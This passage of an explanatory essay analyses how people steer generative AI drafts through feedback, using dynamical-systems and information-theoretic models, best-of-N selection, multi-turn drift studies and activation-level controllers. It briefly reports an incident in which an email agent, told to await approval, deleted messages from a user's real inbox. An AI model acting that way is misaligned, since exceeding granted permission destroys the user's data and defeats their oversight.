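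To hold the story at 0, she has to keep correcting it. If she stops when the error is only 0.01, it passes 0.5 about ten turns later. At +1, an error of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.015 in one turn without her help. The effort of stabilising therefore depends mostly on whether the story would settle where she wants it without her intervention.

**Disrupting.** Suppose she throws out the cosy draft and starts again from a neutral one, at 0 plus some random variation that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The equation is symmetric about 0, so the story is equally likely to end at −1 or +1. Half of these disruptions therefore lead back to the pattern she wanted to break, although the first output after each reset looks new. If she wants +1 and resets up to three times, the chance that every attempt fails is one in eight.

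A random kick to the existing draft is less effective than a reset. A story at −1 always returns there after a single kick of up to 0.7 in either direction, because the kick never moves it out of the basin.

Kaplanski found a similar gap between replacing a text and only showing the model a different one. In loops where the model paraphrased only its latest output, replacing that output with inserted text changed the final cluster in 92% to 98% of runs. When the model saw the inserted text for one step but its own output carried on as the draft, the final cluster changed in 18% to 32% of runs. He notes that the high figure is largely built into the method, since the inserted text becomes the new draft. But a writer who pastes in a different opening has the same advantage over one who only comments on the old one, at least in software that keeps just the latest draft.

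### Where the analogy fails

The example has one dimension, so a push can only help or hinder. A real draft can change in many ways at once. "Make it darker" may alter the plot, the length and the keeper's character along with the tone, and correcting one of these can undo an earlier correction to another. The boundary between two basins is then more than a single point, and it may be easy to cross in one direction and nearly impossible to cross in another. A differently worded request can therefore succeed where a stronger one fails.

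Nobody can write the equation for a real session, either. Tacheny notes that the usual stability theorems assume a smoothness that researchers can't verify for a model rewriting text. In Amo Alonso and Pavone's framework, the person chooses the intervention but can't predict how it will enter the next context. The writer therefore doesn't know how large her push is, where the boundary lies or whether she has reached turn nine or turn ten. She can ask for a few neutral revisions to see which way the draft moves, but each revision also adds to the context.

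Even the number of basins depends on how they are counted. Kaplanski normally divides the outputs into 12 clusters, but a method that looks for dense regions found only two in his text-continuation loops. Some of the "switches" between his 12 clusters may therefore be movements within one large basin. The share of runs that moved to a new cluster and stayed there after a 400-token insertion also varied, from 10% with four clusters to 16% with 12 and 39.5% with the density method.

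The target in the example also stays at +1 throughout. Davis describes attractor landscapes that change as people and systems work together, and a writer's aim can change too. She may see the story at −0.3, halfway through a redirection, and decide that she likes it there. Her task then changes from redirecting the draft to stabilising it at a point where it will not stay unless she keeps correcting it.

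## How feedback shifts the next output, and how much it can carry

In the two-basin example, the writer could set her feedback to any number. In a real session she can only type a comment, pick one of several variants or change the text herself. These kinds of feedback act on the loop at different points, and each leaves a different record for later turns.

### Correcting, choosing and editing

A written correction changes the context. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a generative model as drawing its output from a conditional distribution, p(x | c), which gives the probability of each possible output x for a context c. The comment "colder" therefore makes restrained drafts more likely and drafts in which the keeper weeps less likely, without ruling any draft out.

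A comment affects the output only while the software keeps it in the context. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an email agent to suggest deletions but wait for her approval. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but the agent began deleting messages when she used it on her real inbox, which was much larger. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) suggests that the rule dropped out of the model's working memory as the extra mail went in. That explanation is uncertain, because the agent later said it remembered the rule.

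Some systems are designed so that a prompt keeps influencing later outputs. In *Participatory Evolution of Artificial Life Systems via Semantic Feedback*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a program that turns a prompt such as "gather like magnets" into two lists of numbers. One sets the starting behaviour of a swarm of particles, and the other biases the search in every later generation.

Choosing among variants does not at first change the model's probabilities, because the model has already written the three endings and the writer only discards two. Her choice affects the next draft only if the chosen ending enters the context, and in an ordinary chat the rejected endings stay there too. The transcript also shows which ending she picked but not why, so if she liked the returned letter because the scene was quiet, the next draft may still contain much more about the wall.

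A direct edit changes the work without going through the model. When the writer deleted the paragraph about loneliness, she could be certain it was gone from her version. She could also have typed a sentence that the model would almost never produce. But an edit includes no instruction about later drafts, so the next revision may bring the loneliness back. Even if she pastes the shortened text into the same chat, the longer version remains in the transcript. If she adds "keep the loneliness out" to the pasted text, the model has both the current draft and an instruction for later revisions.

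### What a choice does to the odds

Selection is the easiest of these to describe mathematically, because the person adds no new material. Let p(x) be the probability that the model produces output x, and let r(x) be a score for how much the person likes it. A preference of strength β then gives the "tilted" distribution:

p′(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β r(x))

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If 5% of a model's drafts are restrained, and those score 1 while all others score 0, the restrained share rises to 13% at β = 1, 28% at β = 2 and 89% at β = 5. An output that the model never produces still has a probability of zero, however large β is.

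*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reason for this formula. The tilted distribution has the highest average score of any distribution, after subtracting a penalty for moving away from p. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p′(x)/p(x)) over outputs drawn from p′. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

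A person can't tilt a distribution directly, however. She looks at N drafts and takes one. If a wanted kind of draft has probability p and the drafts are independent, the chance that the batch contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.05 and four drafts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. She would need 14 drafts for an even chance and 59 for a 95% chance.

Many papers gave the KL divergence between best-of-N selection and the original model as exactly log N − (N − 1)/N. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. For N = 4 it is 0.64 nats. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs and the person prefers one of them. The true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when every single output is so rare that a batch hardly ever contains the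 same one twice and the scores have no ties. The bound is loose for the restrained drafts, if the writer cares only about restraint and otherwise picks at random:

| Drafts in the batch | Chance of a restrained one | Upper bound on the shift (nats) | Actual shift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 14 | 51% | 1.71 | 0.87 |
| 59 | 95% | 3.09 | 2.66 |

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same bound more generally, so it also covers continuous outputs such as those of image models.

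Picking the best of N drafts makes any output at most N times as likely. This follows from Beirami and colleagues' formula for the selected distribution. If the model writes a particular ending once in a thousand attempts, choosing among four drafts raises its chance to only four in a thousand at most. Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected draft beats a single fresh one at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 80% for four drafts.

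People don't always pick the draft they would score highest. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a selector that favours high scores without always taking the top one. As the number of drafts, N, grows, the distribution of its choices approaches the tilted distribution, and the KL divergence between them shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. With a large enough batch, someone who chooses inconsistently may therefore match the tilted distribution more closely than someone who always picks the highest-scoring draft.

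The assumption of independent drafts fits a writer who presses "regenerate" four times, but not her request for three endings in one reply, because the model writes the second ending with the first in its context. If that makes the endings more varied, her chance of seeing a rare kind is higher than the formula gives.

### When choices add up

Choosing the best of four drafts ten times takes the work further than choosing once among forty only if each new batch starts from the previous winner. Suppose the person wants a darker draft, and each variant's darkness differs from its starting point by a random amount, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of four is then on average 1.03 darker than the starting point. If all ten batches start from the original request, the best of the forty drafts is on average 2.16 darker. If each batch starts from the previous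 winner, the average gain after ten rounds is 10.3.

This calculation assumes that revisions keep everything the writer has gained, but in Perez and colleagues' chains, models often pulled texts back toward the model's own level. If each new batch keeps only half of the earlier gain, the work settles at 2.06, slightly worse than the best of forty independent drafts. Selection over many turns therefore works better than independent drafting only if the chosen draft is in the context and the model preserves most of it.

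### Breeding pictures by choice

People steered programs by repeated choice long before chatbots. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins described a program that drew branching figures called biomorphs. The user picked one, and the program filled the next screen with its slightly mutated offspring. In Karl Sims's installation *Galápagos* (1997), as Li and colleagues recount, gallery visitors guided the evolution of virtual creatures by selecting the ones they liked. In this method, called interactive evolution, the person's choices replace a formula for scoring beauty.

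The person is also the slowest part of such a system. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) note in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* that fatigue limited how long people could keep most of the early tools running. One remedy is to get more out of each choice. *Diffusion Crossover* (2026), for example, uses a diffusion model to combine the images users choose, partly to reduce the burden on them.

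Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016, spread the work over many users instead. Each of its images came from a small neural network that computed colours from coordinates. A user chose one or more parents from 15 images, and the site mutated their networks to make the next 15. An average session lasted a little over 20 generations, which meant looking at some 300 images. Users could then publish a result for anyone else to continue from, so no individual had to make all the choices behind a complicated picture. According to *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017), they published more than 10,000 images.

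Some of the best images came from people who weren't looking for them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how Kenneth Stanley, one of Picbreeder's creators, started breeding variants of an alien face and ended up with a car after a few choices. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a user whose egg mutates into a teapot and who carries on with the teapot.

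Woolley and Stanley then tested Picbreeder's algorithm with a fixed target, replacing the human choices with automatic selection for resemblance to a particular published image. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that the algorithm could not find images such as the skull and the butterfly again. A likely reason is that the skull's ancestors need not look like a skull, so selecting for resemblance discards them.

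The difficulty seems to come from combining a strict measure of resemblance with small random changes, rather than from simply having a target. Earle and colleagues cite later attempts that did better, either by rewarding variety along with resemblance or by directly adjusting the numbers in a network of fixed structure. A person can apply a looser standard and keep an odd picture because it has promising eyes. Even so, users who tried to reproduce a given face by selection in *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) rated their success at only 2.2 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for a shoe.

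The usefulness of feedback also depends on the variants offered. In a 40-person experiment reported in *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs* (Owaki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), participants came closer to a target wheel when the software searched a space built from workable designs. Only 30,502 of the 2.45 million combinations of settings in the original space had passed the researchers' checks, so a person searching that space could be choosing among four unworkable wheels, which gives the software very little information.

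The writer can follow an unexpected draft that interests her if she would be happy with any good ghost story. But if the letter has to stay shut, she still needs a way to get a draft in which it does.

### How many bits a response carries

A yes or no conveys at most one bit, and a choice among four variants at most two, since log₂ 4 = 2. A written comment can convey much more. Control theory relates the amount of information conveyed to how closely anyone can keep a system in a desired state.

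The oldest of these results is the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out in the 1950s. Suppose disturbances come in D forms and the controller has R responses. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response, at least D/R outcomes remain possible. A writer who faces 32 kinds of flawed draft and has only four buttons ("shorter", "longer", "warmer" and "colder") can't reduce the results to fewer than eight kinds.

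A short comment can achieve a lot when the model's training already covers what the person means. For example, "Fix the spelling" works on a thousand drafts with different misspellings because the model supplies the right corrections for each. A short comment achieves much less when the person's aim is specific to them.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, separate what a controller can achieve blindly from what it gains by observing. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which is 0 when the state X is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin. If ΔH is the amount by which control reduces the entropy, then

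ΔH(closed loop) ≤ ΔH(open loop) + I(X; C)

The open-loop term is the largest reduction that any single action can achieve, from any starting distribution, without observation. The mutual information I(X; C) is the number of bits shared by the state X and the controller's action C. Each bit of observation therefore adds at most one bit of control.

Touchette and Lloyd give a small example in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. A system is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller can only leave it alone or flip it. Flipping it without reading the state leaves it just as uncertain. A controller that reads the state correctly can always produce 0, which removes one bit of uncertainty. If the reading is wrong 10% of the time, it carries only 0.53 bits of information, and control removes exactly that much uncertainty.

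A writer who asks for "the opposite tone" without reading the draft doesn't know which tone she will get. If she instead pastes in a finished paragraph, that paragraph will be the same whatever the model wrote before, so she doesn't need to read the draft. A model's pull toward an attractor also belongs to the open-loop term, since it narrows the range of outputs without anyone observing them. Low entropy doesn't guarantee quality, though. A loop that always ends with a weeping keeper has hardly any entropy, but the ending may still be bad.

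Touchette and Lloyd's inequality covers a single step. For a process that continues from turn to turn, the corresponding result is the data-rate theorem, which *Control Capacity* (2017) states for

xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + uₜ + wₜ

Here x is the error, u the correction and w a random disturbance. If |a| is greater than 1, errors grow by themselves, and a controller can keep them bounded only if it receives more than log₂|a| bits per turn. Each turn stretches the range of possible errors by a factor of |a|, and a message of R bits narrows it by a factor of 2ᴿ, so 2ᴿ must be greater than |a|.

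In the two-basin example, *a* was about 1.5 for a story halfway between cosy and dark. Holding the story there takes more than log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits a turn. Three yes-or-no answers over five turns are just enough, averaging 0.6 bits a turn. The general form of the theorem in *Optimal Linear Control over Channels with Signal-to-Noise Ratio Constraints* (2012) implies that when several properties are unstable at once, their requirements add up. If length drifted from its target at the same rate as tone, the writer would need more than 1.17 bits a turn to control both.

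Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) prove in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that a controller receiving one of a fixed set of messages every turn needs a set of at least ⌊a⌋ + 1 messages, and that this many is enough. Here a is the factor by which an uncorrected error grows each turn, and ⌊a⌋ is a rounded down. For a = 1.5, two messages are enough. In the simplest case, where no disturbance exceeds B, these can be "too dark" and "too cosy", and the error eventually stays within B/(1 − a/2), or 4B. This scheme depends on a formula that fixes the size of every correction in advance. In a chat, "too dark" has no agreed size, so the writer may need extra words to say how much.

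### When feedback comes late

If the writer responds only on every fifth turn, an error grows by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, between her corrections. She can make up for the missing messages with a fuller one, but it has to carry more than 2.9 bits, so she needs at least eight different messages to choose from. *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) supports combining messages this way. For a given system and starting point, the total number of bits that suffices depends only on the time elapsed, and extra bits sent early reduce the number needed later.

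But a fuller message can't stop the error from growing between corrections. Even if the writer removes an error completely, new disturbances of up to B per turn can build into an error of as much as 13.2B by her next correction five turns later. If she corrected the error perfectly at every turn, it would never exceed B.

These figures assume a linear process with a known growth rate, a fixed target and corrections that take effect exactly. Nobody has measured that rate for a writing session, and near an attractor small errors shrink without any feedback. The theorem also assumes that messages arrive intact, but a model may misread a comment. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that the requirement is stricter for noisy channels. With many of these channels, very large errors remain possible even under the best controller, and their probability falls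 only as a power of their size.

The timing of feedback has become a practical matter with agents, in which a model takes many actions between one human response and the next. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn in its coding agent, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

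New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, even though experienced users let the agent act without approval more than twice as often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The model itself classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches, which replaces a long wait for feedback with a quick selection.

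People can intervene less often without getting worse results. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In terms of the data-rate theorem, errors may have grown more slowly with the better models. An agent that runs tests on its code also gets corrections from the test results, not just from people.

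Human attention is becoming scarce. Fortin (2026) summarises a study of Anthropic's workforce in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*. By August 2026, the agents that employees had started were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Interactive sessions were idle about 80% of the time, waiting for a person to answer. An agent that continues without waiting saves that time, but it can make an error worse and leave more work to undo.

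Many people now also divide their attention among several agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, ran three or more at once at some point each week. If a person's total feedback stays the same, each agent gets fewer bits. But most business use still seems to happen with people around. Kharazian (2026) reports in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that Sunday's share of the week's AI usage fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card spending. These figures indicate when people start the work, but they don't measure how often people correct it.

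Someone who can rarely give feedback can put more into the first instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people typically made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. An expert may be able to rule out in advance many mistakes that a beginner would have to correct later.

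## Stabilising: keeping the work on course

A detailed first instruction helps only while it still influences later drafts. As a session goes on, the context fills with the model's drafts and the person's later remarks, so the instruction makes up a shrinking share of it. Any of these drafts or remarks can move the work away from the original request.

### How a session goes off course

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured what happens when a user supplies the requirements piece by piece. They took 600 instructions from existing tests, such as to write a Python function or a database query, and split each into fragments. One problem is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready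 for the snowball fight, and later messages give the numbers. A second language model simulated the user and revealed at most one fragment per turn.

The experiment covered 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Models scored 39% lower on average when an instruction was split across several messages than when they received it all at once. The rewording explains little of this drop, since models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the fragments in a single message. Their ability, measured by their score in a good run (the 90th percentile of ten attempts), fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

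Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to offer a complete solution too early, fill the gaps with guesses, and then build on those guesses. If a model gives the keeper a dead wife in the first draft of the lighthouse story, it may treat her as part of the request in later drafts.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, directly tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They replayed finished conversations with the same user messages, but replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped most on tasks that involved calling software functions and did harm in programming, presumably because the earlier code contained useful work. Some reversals were probably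 due to chance, but on 40 selected conversations the replacement raised the average score by 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with regenerating the last answer without replacing earlier replies.

Models can also drift from a brief that they can still restate accurately. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with five to eight firm constraints each. Over six turns, a scripted user asked for improvements such as "Make it more novel". When asked to restate the brief in exchanges kept out of the main conversation, the models did so with 97% accuracy. Yet human raters found an outright violation in 37% of the proposals written under this pressure, compared with 8% of those written in one go. Adherence was about 0.33 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, when the user typed only "Continue" instead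 of asking for improvements. This suggests that much of the drift came from the requests for improvement rather than the number of turns.

### Does drift keep growing?

If every turn adds some drift, a long session should end far from its goal. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift instead levels off and that reminders can lower the level. They measure it by comparing a model's probabilities for the next token with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which receives the same conversation and the original goal. The divergence D is the KL divergence between the two, so it is zero when they agree exactly. Their model of how it changes from turn to turn is:

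D₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g is the systematic change, η is random variation no larger than ε, and δ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. The equilibrium D* is the level at which the expected change is zero. g acts as a restoring force if it is positive below D* and negative above D*.

They ran two kinds of experiment with LLaMA-3.1-8B, LLaMA-3.1-70B and Qwen2-7B:

- **Rewriting.** Over eight turns, a model rewrote a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal tone and 100 to 200 words. The user's messages increasingly conflicted with this, asking for a conversational tone or a personal anecdote. Reminders came at turns 3 and 6.
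- **Customer service.** In τ-bench, a simulation of shop and airline service, the tested models played the customer, who had a fixed goal. Reminders came at turns 4 and 7.

Divergence fluctuated without growing steadily in either setting. In customer service, reminders lowered average divergence by 6% to 12%. A judging model also rated the responses 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale. However, another summary in the same paper reports gains of 0.2 to 0.6 points and divergences less than a tenth as large. In some runs, drift resumed after a reminder.

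Dongre and colleagues estimated the equilibrium by fitting a straight line, Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ, which crosses zero at D* = −a/b. The estimates appear to come from the rewriting task, where divergences were around 15 to 18 for the LLaMA models, compared with 6 or 7 in customer service.

| Model | D* without reminders | D* with reminders | Slope b without | Slope b with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | −0.96 | −1.25 |
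| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 14.8 | 15.7 | −1.05 | −1.01 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 20.4 | 17.6 | −1.43 | −2.44 |

Reminders lowered the estimate for the smaller LLaMA model but slightly raised it for the larger one.

Pure noise can also produce the negative slopes that Dongre and colleagues treat as evidence of a restoring force. If D is drawn independently at every turn, with mean μ and variance σ², a high value is usually followed by a lower one because most values are lower. The covariance between the change and the current level is −σ², so the slope is −σ²/σ² = −1. The estimated equilibrium is μ, and the line explains half of the variance in the changes. Two of the three fits without reminders have slopes close to −1 and explain 49.4% of the variance. One of these is for GPT-4.1 compared with itself, where there should be almost no drift to correct.

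The fits also seem to rest on very little data. All six reported rank correlations are values that exactly seven points can give, which suggests that each line was fitted to seven points from a single averaged eight-turn run. In a series this short, even a random walk, which has no restoring force, tends to produce a negative slope.

According to the fitted line, each turn multiplies a deviation from equilibrium by 1 + b. At b = −1 the multiplier is zero, so one turn's divergence can't be used to predict the next. At b = −2.44 the multiplier is −1.44, so a deviation of 1 becomes −1.44 and then 2.1, as with the overcorrecting writer. The process would therefore move away from the supposed equilibrium of 17.6.

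The paper's formula for the size of the remaining deviation has a problem as well:

|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ |D₀ − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ)

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and δ̄ is the average correction. The first term fades over time. If δ̄ is greater than ε, the right-hand side eventually becomes negative, but a distance cannot be negative. Yet this is the case in which the paper expects reminders to lower the equilibrium. For a linear process, a constant correction δ lowers the equilibrium by δ/(1 − λ), and D eventually stays within ε/(1 − λ) of the new level despite noise. With λ = 0.5, ε = 1 and δ = 2, the level falls by 4 and D stays within 2 of it, whereas the printed formula tends to −2. The effect of a single correction of 2 would shrink to 0.25 three turns later, so drift could easily resume. However, the text of a real reminder stays in the context and may keep working.

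The remaining evidence is that divergence didn't rise over these short conversations. This is evidence against inevitable decay, but the level of divergence is hard to interpret. A model that writes differently from GPT-4.1 has a high D from the first turn, before any drift. In the rewriting task, following the user's latest request also counts as drift. To better test for a restoring force, researchers could disturb some conversations and check whether their divergence returns over several turns to the level of undisturbed ones.

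Other studies often find an early loss followed by a plateau. Laban and Hayashi split instructions into two to eight fragments and found that two were enough to cause most of the loss. *AMEL* (2026) had models judge items after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, nine in ten of them the same. The resulting bias did not grow with the number of verdicts. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used threads of real patients' questions and found that GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 after the first question and then roughly levelled off, while a Llama model's score declined at every turn. Some of the decline may be because follow-up questions are harder.

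The pattern varies with the model and with what is measured. Under Kruthof's requests for improvement, adherence levelled off after the second turn, but the proposals kept getting more complicated. *ContextEcho* (2026) tracked how coding agents described themselves over 1,500 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had drifted at the first step and Sonnet 4.6 by the 25th, while Opus 4.1 stayed below the study's threshold for drift throughout. Results can also settle at a poor level, and a stable average can hide the widening gap between good and bad runs that Laban and Hayashi measured.

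### Restating the goal

The simplest way to hold a course is to repeat the request. Laban and Hayashi tried this on four of their tasks, either repeating all earlier fragments in every message or adding one full recap at the end:

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| One fragment per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Earlier fragments repeated every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
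| Full recap at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final recap recovered about half of the loss, but it is less realistic because people rarely know which turn will be the last.

Handa and Azad (2026) found in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* that reminders worked better in some systems. They tested ten models that answered questions with the help of retrieved documents. Splitting the questions across messages lowered scores by 11.7% on average. Restating the earlier messages could recover the whole loss when the search method first picked out names or keywords from the question. One model, Gemma-4-31B, lost only 0.7 points from the splitting.

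A reminder does less when the model already has the goal in its context. Kruthof had models go back over the brief after the second and fourth turns. This reduced violations for some models but not others, and the proposals still became more complicated. If the writer asks for "more drama" at every turn, repeating that the tone should be restrained gives the model two conflicting instructions. It would be better to change the request for drama.

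A reminder also leaves the earlier drafts in the context. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that corrections can slow drift but never reverse it unless the user clears the context. That conclusion is too strong for a measured property such as length. In an example from Dongre and colleagues with a 130-word limit, LLaMA-3.1-8B wrote 170 words, then 160, then 125 after a reminder. But Li and colleagues' results support the weaker claim that old replies can keep doing harm.

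When a conversation goes wrong, Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new chat. The writer could paste in her best draft with three requirements: the letter stays shut, the tone is restrained, and the story is about 300 words long. The new chat would then contain what she asked for without the model's discarded guesses. She should check the summary first, since the model may list something it made up as one of her requirements.

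Developers can reduce the need for such workarounds. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) puts a second model between the user and the assistant to turn ambiguous messages into explicit instructions. This also reduces the loss. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to answer requests split across turns as they would answer complete ones. The models reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance, which means that much of the loss is a correctable weakness of particular models.

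It is unclear how far these results apply to creative work. Laban and Hayashi tested only analytical tasks, with simulated users who always supplied everything the model needed, and they think real conversations probably go wrong more often. The models they tested did not get worse at translating a document that arrived a few sentences at a time, because each part could be translated separately. A story is harder to divide this way if its ending changes the meaning of its opening.

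### Fixed elements, saved versions and branches

Some requirements are easier to set once than to repeat. *Design Generative AI for Practitioners* (Peng, Mackay and Koch, 2026) describes three tools, including *DesignPrompt*, in which a designer builds a request from separate images, colours and labels. She can keep the colours constant while varying everything else, and can inspect the resulting prompt before sending it. *FusAIn* lets her load a texture from one picture into a digital pen and draw it onto another, and is designed to preserve that picture's other properties. In both tools she specifies what should stay the same as well as what should change.

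Fixed inputs still don't guarantee a fixed output, so designers also need to be able to return to earlier versions. *DesignTrace*, the third tool, addresses what Peng and colleagues call "cumulative generation drift" by laying out versions as connected nodes on a canvas. The designer can go back to one, branch off several alternatives and see how they are related. *From State Changes to Creative Decisions* (2026) contrasts this visual, non-linear record with the version control programmers use, which mainly stores a sequence of discrete changes.

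Saved versions matter because the risk of damage adds up over many revisions. Suppose each revision has a 10% chance of spoiling something the person can't easily recreate. The chance of getting through ten revisions without damage is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If she can restore the previous version and try again, ten good revisions take about 11 attempts on average, assuming she notices any damage at once. If she notices it five turns later, she has to give up those turns or repair the draft by hand.

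Pasting the second draft back into the same chat leaves drafts three to five in the context, as with a direct edit. A true branch restores the context as it stood after the second draft, so the later drafts can't influence the next one.

Creators can reuse parts of old versions as well as start again from them. *HistoryPalette*, an image tool by Benharrak and Pavel (2025), lets creators preview and reuse pieces of their earlier work. *RealityTrace* (2026) proposes that designers also label the links between versions with the reasons for each change. If the writer had noted "cut the loneliness, too sentimental", she would know months later why the paragraph is missing, and could paste the same note into a new chat. The clearest benefit of these tools is that they make drift visible and reversible, though none of the descriptions includes a measure of how much drift the tools prevent.

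### Keeping a feature within a band

The run-time controller that Amo Alonso and Pavone describe, which acts only when a feature such as sentiment leaves a chosen band, can correct drift while the model is still writing. It estimates the feature ζ from the activations h at a given layer:

ζ = W · h + b

The researchers find the weights W and the constant b beforehand from labelled examples. The band runs from ζ_min to ζ_max. If the reading is above it, the controller adds

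u = (ζ_max − ζ) × W / ‖W‖²

to the activations, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Below the band, it uses ζ_min instead.

Suppose there are only two activations, ζ measures how sentimental the text is, and the band runs from 0 to 5. Let h = (1, 1.5), W = (3, 4) and b = 1. The reading is 3 + 6 + 1 = 10, which is too high. Since ‖W‖² is 25, the correction is (5 − 10) × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8). The new activations are (0.4, 0.7), and the reading is 1.2 + 2.8 + 1 = 5, at the upper edge of the band. The correction has a length of 1, whereas changing only the first activation would take a shift of 1.67, because the reading changes fastest in the direction of W.

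A method that always adds (−0.6, −0.8) would push an acceptable reading of 4 down to −1, outside the band, and would only lower a reading of 20 to 15. The band controller would leave the 4 alone and bring the 20 down to 5 with a correction three times as long. In a test on Llama-3-8B, this kind of controller reduced negative sentiment while the text stayed about as natural as before.

The guarantee covers only the estimate at that layer. Later layers can move the feature out of the band again, so the controller acts repeatedly. If every example that mentions grief is labelled sentimental, the controller will also suppress restrained grief. A plot rule such as "he never opens the letter" may not correspond to any simple weighted sum of activations.

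*The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a one-sided version of the same idea. The paper identifies a direction in a model's activations that separates its usual assistant persona from characters such as a hermit or a ghost. When the activation along this direction falls below a floor, the method raises it to that level, but it sets no upper limit. The floor is roughly the average for ordinary assistant responses. The method works best when applied to 8 neighbouring layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 in Llama 3.3 70B.

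The same study found that a model's position along this axis depended much more on the user's latest message than on its previous position. Requests for a particular authorial voice, such as "rougher, more ironic", were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant persona. A floor meant to keep a model well behaved might therefore also make it harder for the model to write in the voice a novelist wants.

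### When the held course is wrong

Every stabilising method assumes that the target is worth keeping. Suppose that, on the tone scale from −1 (cosy) to +1 (dark), the lighthouse story would work best at 0.8, but the writer steers it towards 0.2. The average squared distance from the best tone is the squared error of her target plus the variance of the drafts around that target. If the drafts have a standard deviation of 0.5, this is 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61. Tighter control that cuts the standard deviation to 0.1 lowers the total to 0.37, but no amount of control can lower it below 0.36 while the target stays at 0.2. Moving the target to 0.8 would lower the total to 0.25, even with the original standard deviation of 0.5.

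*Inkspire* (2025) cites research in which designers using generative AI became fixated on early ideas and explored fewer new ones. Their final prompts tended to resemble their first ones, with small changes meant to make the system produce what they had originally imagined. Reminders and fixed elements could strengthen this habit by making the first idea easier to keep. Saved versions are less likely to do so, because designers can try another idea and still return to the earlier one.

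## Redirecting: moving the work toward a chosen target

A designer who drops her first idea still has to get the model to produce the new one. If the result falls short, she may need a different model because this one can't produce what she wants, or she may need a better way of steering because the model can produce it but her feedback isn't guiding it there.

### Two kinds of shortfall

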